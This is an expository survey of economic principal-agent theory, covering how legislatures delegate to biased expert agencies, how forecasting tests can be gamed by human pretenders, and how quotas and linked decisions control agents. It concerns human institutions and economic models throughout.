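Research in the worked example always succeeds. Ball and Gao (2024), in *Benefiting from Bias*, let it fail. A biased agent chooses how much effort to make, and more effort raises the probability that he learns the state. If the research fails, he learns nothing. The principal sees neither his effort nor whether the research succeeded. They show that her best permitted set takes one of three forms:

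- **Hollow.** The set has a cap and a gap around the action the agent would prefer in ignorance. The cap is higher than it would be for an informed agent, because freedom to choose high actions makes learning more valuable.
- **Interval.** The set is a single range whose cap is below the agent's preferred action in ignorance but above the principal's.
- **High-point.** The set is a range plus one isolated action that both sides consider too high in every state. The agent takes the isolated action only when he learns that the state is very high.

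When all states are equally likely and losses are quadratic, the hollow form is always best if the bias, b, is at most 0.25. At a bias of 0.25, the action an uninformed agent prefers, 0.5 + b, equals the best cap for an informed agent, 1 − b. If the bias is smaller and the principal offers only a range that ends below the uninformed agent's preferred action, adding some higher actions would both encourage learning and improve an informed agent's decisions.

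With a larger bias, the extra freedom harms the principal directly, so a range can be best even though the agent learns less. This happens if the effort gained from each additional reward for learning shrinks quickly. Ball and Gao construct a case in which the high-point form is best, even though it permits an isolated action that nobody wants, because learning takes so much effort. That action gives the agent a reason to look for extreme states, though he seldom uses it.

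### Why some bias can help

A gap encourages learning by punishing an agent whose research fails. The punishment costs the principal less if he is biased.

Suppose the legislature wants the agency to lose an additional 0.04 if its research fails. An unbiased agency that has learned nothing prefers a limit of 0.5, as the legislature does. The legislature has to forbid all limits between 0.3 and 0.7, so it also loses an additional 0.04 when the research fails. An agency with a bias of 0.2 prefers 0.7 when it has learned nothing. If the legislature forbids the limits between 0.5 and 0.9, the agency is indifferent between choosing 0.5 and 0.9. Ball and Gao assume that an indifferent agent picks what the principal prefers, so the agency chooses 0.5, as the legislature would have done in ignorance. The agency still loses the additional 0.04, but the legislature loses nothing from the punishment.

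The bias also distorts the agency's decisions when its research succeeds, but this does little damage if the bias is small. Suppose the permitted set has a gap from 0.4 to 0.6, and an unbiased agency chooses 0.4 after a failure. This adds 0.01 to the legislature's loss. If the agency instead has a bias of 0.02 and the whole permitted set moves up by 0.02, the agency chooses 0.42 after a failure, which adds only 0.0064. After a success, the bias adds 0.02², or 0.0004. The agency's reward for learning is unchanged, so the legislature gains from the bias if research fails more than a tenth of the time.

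Ball and Gao prove that a small bias is better than none if an unbiased agent with unrestricted choice would already work hard enough and respond strongly enough to further incentives. In their main example, both conditions hold if he would succeed more than about 63 per cent of the time. The best bias is never more than about 0.045, and the benefit is small. At a bias of 0.2, the damage from biased decisions is much larger, so these results do not suggest that a legislature should seek an agency with such strong views.

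Whether the principal should delegate the decision also depends on whether the expert still has to acquire the information. When the expert already has the relevant information, the principal often does better to delegate than to ask for advice. Argenziano, Severinov and Squintani (2016), in *Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission*, find that advice may often be better when the expert has to acquire the information. Decisions based on a biased expert's advice can even be more accurate than decisions based on the principal's own research, although the expert is no better at research than she is.

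### Discretion as a reward for expertise

Research on one pollutant may take a few months, but the general expertise an agency needs can take years to build. Gailmard and Patty (2007) argue in *Slackers and Zealots* that an official may invest in such expertise in return for influence over policy, even if the expertise would lose most of its value in another job.

Their model has six steps:

1. The legislature decides how far a new official may move policy away from the status quo.
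2. The official discovers whether he cares about policy. Gailmard and Patty call an official who does a "zealot" and one who does not a "slacker". The legislature cannot see which he is.
3. He decides whether to invest in expertise.
4. An official who invested learns the state. He then chooses a policy within his limits, as does one who did not invest.
5. He decides whether to leave for a better-paid job outside government. If he wants to stay, he keeps his post with some probability, which measures his job security.
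6. The legislature sets new limits for the second term, and either he or a replacement makes policy.

A slacker gains nothing from better policy, so he never invests in expertise and leaves after the first term. A zealot may invest if he expects to use his expertise for long enough. For example, suppose expertise costs 5 and is worth 4 to a zealot in each term, while an outside job pays 1 more than the government. Suppose also that a quarter of new officials are zealots who would invest and choose the policies this zealot likes.

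If the official had to leave after one term, expertise would not be worth acquiring. If he stays, he gains 4 from expert policy in the second term. But if he left, he would have a one-in-four chance of getting that benefit from his replacement, so staying adds only 3. He also gives up 1 in pay by staying, which leaves a net gain of 2. If he keeps his post with probability p, expertise is worth 4 + 2p to him, so he acquires it only if p is at least one half.

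If half of new officials were zealots, the investment would be worth only 4 + p to an official, and he would need complete job security to make it. A committed official can therefore have less reason to become an expert when many of his colleagues are also committed, because he can leave the work to them.

Paying less than outside employers helps separate zealots from slackers. If the government paid more, slackers would stay too, without learning anything. But if the pay gap is too large, zealots will also leave.

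The legislature in this model does not have to promise officials discretion in advance, because once an official is an expert, it gains by letting him use what he knows. It gives no discretion to an official it knows to be ignorant, and usually gives a newcomer less than an experienced expert, because the newcomer may be a slacker. It does have to protect officials' jobs, since otherwise an official may lose his post before he benefits from his investment in expertise.

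Gailmard and Patty assume that the legislature can see whether the official invested in expertise, but they argue that he would still have an incentive to invest if it could not. Only zealots with expertise accept lower pay to stay, so the legislature can infer that an official who stays is an expert, which it could not infer about a new official.

There are two possible outcomes. In one, officials have no discretion, nobody becomes an expert and everyone leaves after the first term. In the other, the zealots become experts and stay, but they use their discretion to move policy towards their own views. The legislature cannot get experts who would faithfully carry out any elected government's wishes, as reformers of the American civil service hoped. An official who is indifferent to policy would do this if he had the expertise, but he has no reason to acquire it.

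The legislature prefers the first outcome if officials' views are too far from its own or if there is little uncertainty about which policy is right. Gailmard and Patty also rule out bonuses for expertise, which were rare in the American civil service. If the legislature could recognise expertise and pay enough for it, it might not need zealots. The model offers an explanation of why protected jobs and expert agencies go together, but Gailmard and Patty do not test it against data.

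### Making regulations harder to issue

A legislature or court can also influence how much research an agency does by changing the amount of work required to issue a regulation. Stephenson (2007), in *Bureaucratic Decision Costs and Endogenous Agency Expertise*, finds that requiring more work may increase or reduce research, depending on what the agency would do without the research.

Suppose an agency is considering a ban on asbestos. The ban is worth either 10 or −6 to the agency, with equal probability. Without research, the agency expects to gain 2 and issues the ban. With research, it issues the ban only when it is worth 10, and so gains 5 on average. Research is therefore worth 3. Procedures that make the ban costly to issue change this value:

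| Cost of issuing the ban | Average gain without research | Average gain with research | Value of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Research is most valuable when the cost is 2, because an agency without evidence is then indifferent between issuing the ban and doing nothing. Below 2, an extra burden makes the agency less willing to issue the ban without evidence. Above 2, an agency without evidence would do nothing, and an extra burden reduces what it could gain by finding that the ban was justified.

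Suppose the research costs 3.5. With no burden, the agency issues the ban without investigating, and a court that shares the agency's views but ignores the cost of research gains 2 on average. If the court imposes a burden of 1.5, research is worth 3.75 to the agency, which is more than it costs, so the agency investigates and the court's average gain rises to 5. The burden has this effect even if the required paperwork contains nothing useful and the court cannot tell good research from bad.

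A court that disagrees with the agency wants a burden large enough to correct the agency's bias but also wants to encourage research, and these aims may conflict. Stephenson shows that the best burden lies between the levels that would serve each aim separately. A court may therefore impose a burden even if it favors regulation more than the agency does. If an uninformed agency would not regulate, the court may instead prefer to make regulation easier. A legislature can have a similar effect by requiring the agency to justify inaction.

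When an agency has several options, the overseer can encourage research by raising the cost of the one the agency would choose without it. A gap of around 0.7 has a similar effect in the pollutant case. Raising the cost of other options discourages research, because it makes the agency more confident in its uninformed choice.

### When the agent wants to look moderate

Szalay's agent cares about making the right decision, but many officials also want to keep their jobs. Liu's *Constraining to Motivate* studies an official whose principal decides whether to keep him after seeing his decision but before seeing its result.

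The official can keep the status quo (0) or choose a moderate reform (1) or a radical one (3). Suppose the moderate reform is right with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.2. A loyal official wants the right policy, while a disloyal one always prefers the status quo. The official's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen policy and the one the official wants, and keeping the post is worth 2.

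An official who keeps the status quo looks disloyal and loses his post, even if keeping it was right. The moderate reform is safe, so a loyal official who is uninformed chooses it. Information would change his decision only when the radical reform was right, which happens in a fifth of cases, and would then save him a loss of 4. Learning is therefore worth 0.8 to him. If he didn't care about his post, he would also use the information to keep the status quo when that was right, and learning would be worth 1. If learning costs 0.9, an official who wants to keep his post therefore doesn't learn, although one who didn't care about it would.

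The principal can change this by removing the status quo as an option. A disloyal official then chooses the moderate reform, since it is the closest to what he wants. This gives the principal reason to replace anyone who chooses it and keep anyone who chooses the radical reform. A loyal official who learns that the radical reform is right avoids a loss of 4 and keeps a post worth 2, a gain of 6. This happens in a fifth of cases, so learning is worth 1.2 to him, more than the 0.9 he gives up to learn.

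Removing the status quo as an option works even though neither official would have chosen it, because while it was available, an official who chose the moderate reform looked loyal by comparison. Liu gives the example of pilot programmes in China in which local officials had authority to try reforms but could not leave things as they were.

Removing the moderate reform can also restore learning. Which of the two restrictions works better depends on how likely each state is and how much the official values his post. Removing the radical reform never restores learning, because the moderate reform stays safe and the official can no longer act on the finding that made research most valuable.

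However, removing the status quo makes learning possible but does not guarantee it. When the cost of learning is 0.9, there is another equilibrium in which both kinds of official still choose the moderate reform without learning, and the principal keeps them. This leaves her no worse off than before, but Liu finds that she can end up worse off when there are more than three options.

An alternative is to give the decision to someone whose post does not depend on it, such as a technocrat or an official about to retire. He would learn at a cost of 0.9 and could keep the status quo when it was right. But if he were disloyal, he would always keep it, and the principal could not discipline him. Liu finds that removing the status quo is better if it is seldom the right policy.

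## Testing and choosing the expert

Giving a decision to a technocrat with a secure post makes sense only if he knows his subject, and a principal without expertise may be unable to tell an expert from a pretender. But if the technocrat makes forecasts, she can compare them with what happens, which takes no special knowledge.

### Calibration

Suppose a weather forecaster states a probability of rain every day. The principal cannot prove him wrong from a single day, because rain sometimes falls when the chance of it is 30 per cent. Over many days, however, the principal can check whether he is calibrated, meaning that it rains on about 30 per cent of the days to which he gave a 30 per cent chance, and likewise for every other percentage he uses.

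This check exposes many honest but poor forecasters. Foster and Vohra (2011), in their survey *Calibration*, quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on pundits who made ten-year forecasts between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a probability of 65 per cent, but only 15 per cent of them came true. Pessimists gave bleak scenarios a probability of 70 per cent, and 12 per cent came true.

A forecaster who knows how the principal will test him can do much better without learning anything. A cruder test only compares his average forecast with the share of wet days. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) gives a simple way to pass it. The forecaster starts with a forecast of 50 per cent. After that, he says 100 per cent whenever his forecasts so far add up to less than the number of wet days, and 0 per cent whenever they add up to more. The two totals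 never differ by more than half a day. After 100 days, his average forecast is therefore within half a percentage point of the share of wet days, whatever the weather.

Calibration is harder to fake, because no fixed rule can achieve it for every possible sequence of weather. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains this using an opponent who sees each forecast, makes the event happen if the forecast is below 50 per cent, and prevents it otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points.

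He can escape by randomising, for instance by tossing a coin to choose between forecasts of 30 and 60 per cent, as long as the opponent cannot see the result in advance. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomises in the right way can bring his stated probabilities as close as he likes to the observed frequencies, for any sequence of weather and with no knowledge of meteorology.

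One proof imagines a game against an opponent who chooses the weather to make the forecaster miscalibrated. If the opponent had to reveal his plan first, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day, announce it, and be calibrated. The minimax theorem implies that in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, moving second gives no advantage if both sides can randomise. The forecaster therefore has a randomised strategy that works almost as well when he does not know the plan.

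Adding further checks, such as looking separately at even-numbered days or at days that follow rain, does not help either. Foster and Vohra report in their survey that a forecaster can satisfy any list of such checks in the long run, even an infinite one, as long as its items can be numbered one by one.

### Why other tests fail

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that the problem extends well beyond calibration. Suppose a test reaches a verdict after a finite number of days and has at least a 95 per cent chance of passing a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are. A forecaster who knows nothing can then also have at least a 95 per cent chance of passing, on every possible sequence of data.

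The proof again uses a game between the forecaster and an opponent who controls the weather. If the forecaster knew the opponent's plan, he could announce it as his theory, and because the theory would be true, the test would pass him with a probability of 95 per cent. This holds even if the opponent chooses among several plans at random, because the resulting probabilities also form a theory, which the test has to pass when it is true. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster can therefore do as well without knowing the plan.

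*Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) gives an example of how a pretender could pass a test. Suppose he passes if the weather over ten days is more likely under his theory than under a benchmark that gives rain an even chance every day. There are 1,024 possible ten-day records. He picks one at random, declares it impossible, and spreads its probability over the others. Every other record is then slightly more likely under his theory than under the benchmark, so he fails only if the record he ruled out occurs, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

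Keeping the test secret only partly solves the problem. If the principal draws her test at random and the pretender knows the odds, he can treat the draw itself as a single test and pass it. But he needs to know the odds. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that no single strategy can guarantee him even a small chance of passing every such random test.

They also extend the impossibility result to tests with no deadline, in which the principal may collect data indefinitely and reject the forecaster at any time. Shmaya later removed the requirement that rejection come in finite time. Adding a fee and a penalty for failing such a test does not solve the problem, because an ignorant expert will accept any terms that every informed expert would accept, however small the fee and however heavy the penalty.

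These extensions cover tests that use only the data and the forecasts made along the way. If the expert has to hand over a complete theory at the start, including what he would predict after events that never occur, there are tests he cannot pass by pretending. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg found the first in 2006. But such a test may take extremely long to expose a pretender, and he can avoid it by saying he will know each day's odds only the day before.

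### Comparing two forecasters

A principal with two forecasters can test them against each other. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) that if one of them knows the true probabilities, a simple test will identify him with any desired reliability within a fixed time.

The test compares the probabilities that each forecaster gave to the events that occurred. Suppose rain has a 70 per cent chance every day, the informed forecaster says so, and his rival always says 50 per cent. If it rains on 42 of 60 days, the record is about 140 times as likely under the informed forecasts as under the rival's. The rival cannot avoid this by randomising. Whatever he does, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that his forecasts will ever make the record look 20 times as likely as the true probabilities do. He may escape detection if his forecasts stay close to the true probabilities,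 but then they are nearly as useful as the informed forecaster's.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) uses calibration instead. The principal looks, for example, at the days when one forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance of rain and the other gave 60. If the first knows the true probabilities, it will rain on 30 per cent of those days, so he passes whatever the other does. A pretender fails unless the true probabilities belong to a set that is small in a technical sense.

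Comparing two forecasters is much less informative if both may be ignorant. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2009 that if a test is sure to select a forecaster who knows the truth, two ignorant forecasters can each pass it independently, even with unlimited data. Feinberg and Stewart's modified test can prevent this, but it also fails some true experts.

Payments can deter pretenders whether or not an expert is present. Barreras and Riascos propose paying each forecaster the difference between his score and his rival's, plus a small bonus (*Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts*, 2019). They use the Brier score, which penalises a forecast by its squared distance from what happened. If the true chance of rain is p, a forecaster who says q scores on average 2(p − q)² less than one who says p.

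With a bonus of 0.05, an informed forecaster expects to gain at least 0.05, because no forecast scores better on average than the true probability. An ignorant forecaster might think the chance of rain is either 30 or 70 per cent and fear that his rival knows which. His safest forecast is 50 per cent, but in either case he would score 0.08 less on average than an informed rival and lose 0.03 after the bonus. If he judges the offer by its worst case, he declines. However, two ignorant forecasters can both collect the bonus if they agree to make the same forecast.

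### Narrowing the permitted theories

The impossibility results assume that the principal will accept any theory. Suppose instead she knows that the chance of rain is the same every day, independent of past weather, and is one of ten widely spaced figures. A pretender has to name one figure. If he picks at random, he has a 1 in 10 chance of being right, and with enough data the principal will discover any mistake. He cannot present a lottery over all ten figures as his theory, because its forecasts would change as the data came in, and every permitted theory gives the same forecast each day.

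Pomatto shows more generally that a class of theories is testable if and only if some weighted average of them yields predictions far from those of every theory in the class. The principal can then use that average as a benchmark and pass a forecaster only if his theory makes the data more likely than the benchmark does.

Olszewski and Sandroni point out that this restriction can make the expert unnecessary, because a principal who knew that the days were independent and alike could estimate the chance of rain from past data. The restriction is most useful when she needs the answer before she has enough data to estimate it herself. In *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations*, Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues (2010) design a test for experts who are still learning. The expert names a date by which he will know enough to make a sharp prediction about future frequencies,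 and the principal then checks that prediction.

The principal can also accept turning away experts whose knowledge would be of little use to her. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) considers a tester who starts with views about which theories are likely and updates them as data arrive. Her test can usually separate informed experts from ignorant ones, but it rejects informed experts in cases where she would soon have learned the true probabilities anyway. *Only Valuable Experts Can Be Valued* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues, 2011) similarly finds that a principal can use contracts to screen out pretenders if she tries to attract only experts whose information is valuable for her decision.

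### Making pretence expensive

A principal can also separate a real expert from a pretender by giving the expert something to do that the pretender cannot. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023), in *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, let an informed expert investigate further after he has seen the contract. He receives 250 in advance and must name which of two outcomes will not occur. If that outcome occurs, he pays 600.

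This contract would fail without the chance to investigate. An honest expert may know that the odds are even. He would then expect to pay 300, and so to lose 50 by accepting. If the principal raised the fee to 300 to attract him, a pretender could also break even by tossing a coin.

Now suppose the expert can spend 50 on a study that is right three-quarters of the time. If he considers both outcomes equally likely, he does the study and expects to pay 150, so he gains 250 − 150 − 50 = 50. If he already considers one outcome at least twice as likely as the other, he expects to pay no more than 200, so he gains at least 50 without the study. A pretender who tosses a coin still loses 50 on average, so he declines.

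The contract does not deter someone who is both ignorant and confident. If he is 90 per cent sure of a mistaken belief, he expects to pay only 60, so he gladly accepts. Under Whitmeyer and Zhang's approach, the principal can adjust the penalties to exclude him if she knows what he believes, but she may not know.

A principal may not need to know who is an expert if bad advice cannot hurt her much. *The principal-agent approach to testing experts*, by Olszewski and Peski, describes a principal who follows the expert's forecasts during a grace period whose length he chooses. After that, she dismisses him as soon as her average result, after deducting his pay, falls below what she would have achieved alone. If neither side discounts the future, she does almost as well with an informed expert as she would if he had no interests of his own, and a pretender leaves her hardly worse off than having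 no expert.

All these methods require the principal to see the outcome, and a legislature that sets a pollutant limit may not see it for decades. It could instead test the agency's toxicologists on questions that will be answered sooner, such as the results of laboratory studies in progress. But a toxicologist who predicts these results well may still misjudge how a pollutant affects people over a lifetime.

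### The ally principle

If several candidates have the expertise, the principal also has to consider their preferences. The ally principle predicts that a legislature will give more discretion to an agency that shares its views. Applied to appointments, it implies choosing the expert whose preferences are closest to the principal's own.

A legislature that can choose its agency carefully has less need of rules. In the model of the pollutant limit, the legislature's expected loss under the best cap is 0.0293 if the agency's bias is 0.2 and 0.0087 if it is 0.1. Finding an agency with half the bias reduces the loss by 0.0207, almost twice the 0.0107 reduction from imposing the best cap on the more biased agency instead of leaving it free.

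The legislature can apply the ally principle only if it knows the candidates' views. A candidate who wants the post has a reason to present himself as an ally, and the legislature may have only his past decisions and associations to go by.

In *Spatial Models of Delegation* (2004), Jonathan Bendor and Adam Meirowitz found that the ally principle does not depend on the principal's dislike of risk, which many earlier models had assumed. But the ally principle can fail when agents have to spend resources to acquire their expertise or when the principal cannot commit herself.

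A biased agency can be the better choice if it is more competent. Suppose one agency has no bias but learns the state only some of the time, and otherwise sets the limit at 0.5, while a second has a bias of 0.2 and always learns the state. When the first agency fails to learn the state, the legislature's average loss is 1/12, so the unbiased agency is the better choice only if it learns the state at least 65 per cent of the time. A legislature that cannot tell how competent its candidates are may therefore choose badly even if it knows their views perfectly.

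Monetary policy is an example of the commitment problem. A government may want low inflation but be tempted to use unexpected inflation to raise employment temporarily. Firms and workers foresee this and raise prices and wages in advance, so inflation rises but employment does not. Kenneth Rogoff showed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that such a government does better to appoint a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does, though not infinitely more.

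### Agents who learn more because they disagree

Bias can also make an agent work harder. Canice Prendergast argued in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007) that officials who work mainly because they care about the results should be biased, and that the right direction of the bias depends on the job.

Suppose that one benefit claim in five is fraudulent, and that paying a fraudulent claim costs the public 40. Investigating a claim would reveal any fraud and so save the public 8 on average, but it takes effort that an official counts as a loss of 3. An official who gives the public's losses a quarter of the weight of their own values the investigation at only 2 and pays the claim unchecked. An official who also resents undeserving claimants, and so gives those losses 40 per cent of the weight, values it at 3.2 and investigates.

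A hostile official may also want to reject honest claims, but honest claimants have every reason to appeal, and their complaints limit the damage. His extra effort catches mistaken payments, which no recipient would report. Where the client and the public want the same thing, as when a doctor looks for the right treatment, the better official is one who cares more about the client than the public does.

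Prendergast found that jobs that call for hostile officials tend to attract both the people the principal most wants and those she least wants. For example, a police force may recruit some officers who are keen to catch criminals and others who hope to go easy on them.

An agent can also work harder because he disagrees with the principal about the facts. In *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022), the principal and agent want the same thing but start with different beliefs. There are two policies, each right in one of two states, and the principal gives the first state a probability of 0.7. The agent chooses how much to learn about each state, and the effort this takes depends on how much of his uncertainty he removes.

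Suppose an agent who starts with even odds would learn enough to choose correctly 80 per cent of the time. Their formulas then give the following results:

| Agent's initial probability for the first state | Correct choices in the first state | Correct choices in the second state | Principal's expected share of correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44% | 95% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
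| 0.6 | 89% | 67% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 95% | 44% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0% | 70% |

An agent who shares the principal's belief of 0.7 that the first state holds is too ready to assume that it does, because learning more seems hardly worth the effort to him. An agent with a belief of 0.5 learns more but gives too much attention to the state that the principal considers unlikely. She does best with an agent at about 0.6, who leans the same way as she does but is less sure. An agent at 0.3 is worse than none, because she could be right 70 per cent of the time without him by always choosing the first policy.

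If the principal's belief is m, the best agent's belief is √m/(√m + √(1 − m)), regardless of how hard it is to learn. Ilinov and colleagues find that choosing such an agent typically works better than forbidding some of his options. However, the calculation assumes that the principal's belief is correct and that she can observe the agent's. The gain is also small, at two percentage points in this example. Like the small bias that Ball and Gao recommend, this result supports accepting some disagreement rather than looking for an agent who opposes the principal.

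Yeon-Koo Che and Navin Kartik made a related argument in *Opinions as Incentives* (2009) about an adviser who does not make the decision. If he disagrees with the principal, he expects good evidence to persuade her, so he works harder to find it. Ilinov and colleagues doubt that this would hold if he could choose what kind of evidence to gather, because he might then look for a different kind instead of gathering more.

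### Whether control spoils a willing agent

An agent who cares about his work does some of what the principal wants without being forced to, and the principal may lose part of that goodwill by restricting him. Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested this in an experiment with Swiss students, reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006).

Each agent received 120 points and his principal received none. He could give her any number of his points, and the experimenters doubled whatever he gave. Before he chose, she decided whether to leave him free or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points depending on the version of the experiment. About 70 agents took part in each version. Every agent stated in advance how much he would give with the minimum and without it.

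A selfish agent would give nothing if free and exactly the minimum if controlled, so the principal should always impose it. The actual averages were different:

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift when free | Average gift when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

With a minimum of 5, control halved the average gift and lowered the principal's payoff by about 26 points. With a minimum of 20, control raised her payoff, because the extra amount it forced selfish agents to give exceeded what generous agents held back. About seven in ten principals in the first two versions chose not to impose a minimum, so most seem to have foreseen that control could reduce what they received.

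Many agents who gave less under control said they took it as a sign of distrust. In another version, the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10 themselves, and agents gave significantly more than when principals chose to impose it. This suggests that agents objected more to the principal's decision to impose the limit than to the limit itself.

Later work makes the effect look smaller. In *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 students in all. They again found that many agents gave less when controlled, but the losses were usually too small to make control significantly worse for the principal overall. In *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic found that agents react less badly when they see a good reason for the restriction, such as protecting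 the principal's own money from them.

The agents in these experiments knew nothing that the principal did not, and they were withholding a gift. An expert agency may take a statutory cap less personally, particularly if the cap would apply to any agency doing the same job. However, much of an expert's work resembles the gift, because the principal cannot demand care that she cannot see. The results therefore count most against weak controls, such as requiring a token report, which may offend careful experts while forcing little out of careless ones.

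*Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), a study of telephone fundraisers by Daniel Nagin and colleagues, suggests that people differ in how they respond to weaker monitoring. The fundraisers earned more for each donor they signed up, so they had a reason to report pledges that nobody had made. Their employer called some of the supposed donors back and secretly varied how many false pledges it appeared to detect. When it appeared to detect fewer, some employees reported more false pledges, especially those who thought the employer treated them badly. Many others did not change their behaviour.

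## Controlling an agent over many decisions

The controls described so far mostly apply to each decision separately. An expert agent usually makes many decisions for the same principal, which gives her two more ways to control him. She can limit how often he takes a given action without judging any single case, and she can make his future in the job depend on what he does now.

### A quota for the costly action

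Suppose an insurer relies on a doctor to decide which of 100 patients need an expensive scan. The insurer cannot judge any patient's case but knows that half of such patients need the scan. The doctor gains 3 from scanning a patient who needs it and 1 from scanning a patient who does not. If the insurer pays for every scan he orders, he scans all 100.

If the insurer pays for only 50 scans, the doctor gives them to the 50 patients who need them. Moving a scan from one of these patients to a healthy one would reduce his gain by 2. The insurer gets the right decision in every case, although the doctor still wishes he could scan everyone.

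The quota works because the doctor gains more from scanning patients who need it. If he gained 2 from every scan, he would have no reason to pick the right patients. If he gained 3 from scanning a healthy patient and 1 from scanning a sick one, perhaps because healthy patients take less time, he would scan the 50 healthy patients and none of the sick ones. All 100 decisions would then be wrong, compared with 50 without a quota.

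A quota can also give the doctor a reason to examine his patients. Without one, he scans everybody and gains nothing from knowing who is ill. With 50 scans, he gains 100 in total if he picks patients blindly and 150 if he picks the right ones, so he will examine them as long as this costs him less than 0.5 per patient.

In practice, the number of patients who need a scan varies by chance. If each patient needs one with probability one half, a group of 100 might contain 46 or 53. The doctor uses all 50 scans either way, so some decisions are wrong:

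| Cases under one quota | Average share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% |

Allowing between 45 and 55 scans would not help, because the doctor would always order 55. The table assumes that he sees all the patients before he chooses. If they arrive one at a time, he may run out of scans early, or have some left at the end and use them on patients who do not need them.

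### A budget for strictness

In *Bounded Institutions*, Listokin (2014) applies the same idea to government. He considers a Congress that cannot evaluate research proposals but has a general sense of how many are worth funding. If the National Science Foundation values science more than Congress does but ranks proposals in the same order, Congress should give it a fixed budget and let it choose the projects. Grading curves work similarly, since a dean can fix the share of top grades without reading any exams.

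In the pollutant case, the legislature could require the agency's limits to average 0.5 across all the pollutants it regulates. An agency with a bias of 0.2 would like to make every limit stricter by 0.2, but it can tighten one only by loosening another. With squared losses, it does best to spread the adjustment evenly. It therefore sets each limit at

s + (0.5 − average state of the pollutants on its list).

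The bias no longer appears in this expression. The only remaining error comes from the difference between the average state on the list and 0.5. With n pollutants, the legislature's expected loss per pollutant is 1/(12n). With three pollutants the loss is 0.028, slightly below the 0.0293 under the best cap. With ten it is 0.008, and it would be the same if the bias were 0.4.

A budget removes only the bias that all the cases share. Suppose half of the agency's pollutants are industrial chemicals, and the agency has a bias of 0.4 against these and none against the rest. Under a single budget, it makes the industrial limits too strict by 0.2 and the others too loose by 0.2. The legislature loses 0.04 per pollutant, however long the list is. The legislature can correct this by setting a separate budget for each group, if it knows which pollutants the agency is biased against.

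The legislature must also know the right average. If the true average is 0.6 and the legislature requires 0.5, every limit is too loose by about 0.1, and a longer list does not reduce that error. Listokin therefore recommends budgets for large, predictable caseloads and advises against them for irregular ones. A fixed budget would not suit the American disaster relief agency well, because one hurricane can change how much it needs to spend.

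### The general result on linked decisions

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, prove a much more general result for decisions that depend on several people's private preferences. They credit Robert Townsend with an early special case, which concerns insurance against low income. The insured person always has a reason to claim that his income is low, but a limit on the number of claims makes him save them for periods when it really is low.

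Their method works as follows:

1. The designer picks a rule that says which decision to make for each combination of preferences.
2. Each person reports his preferences for every one of K similar decisions.
3. His reports must match the known frequencies. If people feel strongly about a quarter of such decisions, he has to claim strong feelings about exactly a quarter of them.
4. The designer applies the rule to each decision as if the reports were true.

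As K grows, the share of decisions that differ from the rule falls towards zero. The method needs no payments, and groups of participants gain almost nothing by coordinating their reports.

The rule has to be efficient, meaning that no other rule would make someone better off on average without making anyone worse off. Suppose a participant could gain by swapping his reports on two decisions. The swap doesn't change the frequency of his reports, so on average it doesn't affect anyone else. The designer could then have built the swap into the rule and made him better off without making anyone else worse off, so the rule was not efficient.

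This argument assumes that each person cares only about the decision and his own preferences. But the facts an expert reports also determine what is good for the principal, so a swap can benefit him and harm her, as when the doctor prefers to scan healthy patients. She therefore also needs the expert to gain most from the action in the cases where she wants it.

The designer must also know the frequencies, and Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that the decisions are independent of one another. If one newly discovered mechanism makes a family of pollutants dangerous, the average over many pollutants may still be far from what the legislature expected.

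Linking even two decisions can help. In an example from the paper's extended version (2004), two people vote on two questions, and each may care strongly or weakly about either question. If they vote on each question separately and toss a coin when they disagree, the person who cares less prevails half the time. If each must name one question as more important, the person who cares less prevails only a quarter of the time. But *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions*, a working paper on voting, shows that no finite number of linked decisions achieves full efficiency.

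Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected one claim in the published theorem, that participants would lie only as often as the quota forced them to. Participants may prefer to lie more often. Suppose an agency has to ban one pollutant, limit one and label one, but two of the three warrant a ban and the third a limit. The agency could make a single mistake by banning one of the two worst pollutants, labelling the other and limiting the third. If it considers a label far too lax for a pollutant that warrants a ban, it will limit that pollutant and label the third, which makes two mistakes. Ball and colleagues show that the share of such lies still falls towards zero as the number of decisions grows.

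### What the job is worth

A quota does not require the principal to inspect any cases. If she can inspect some, a long relationship also makes each inspection more effective, because an agent she catches can lose his job.

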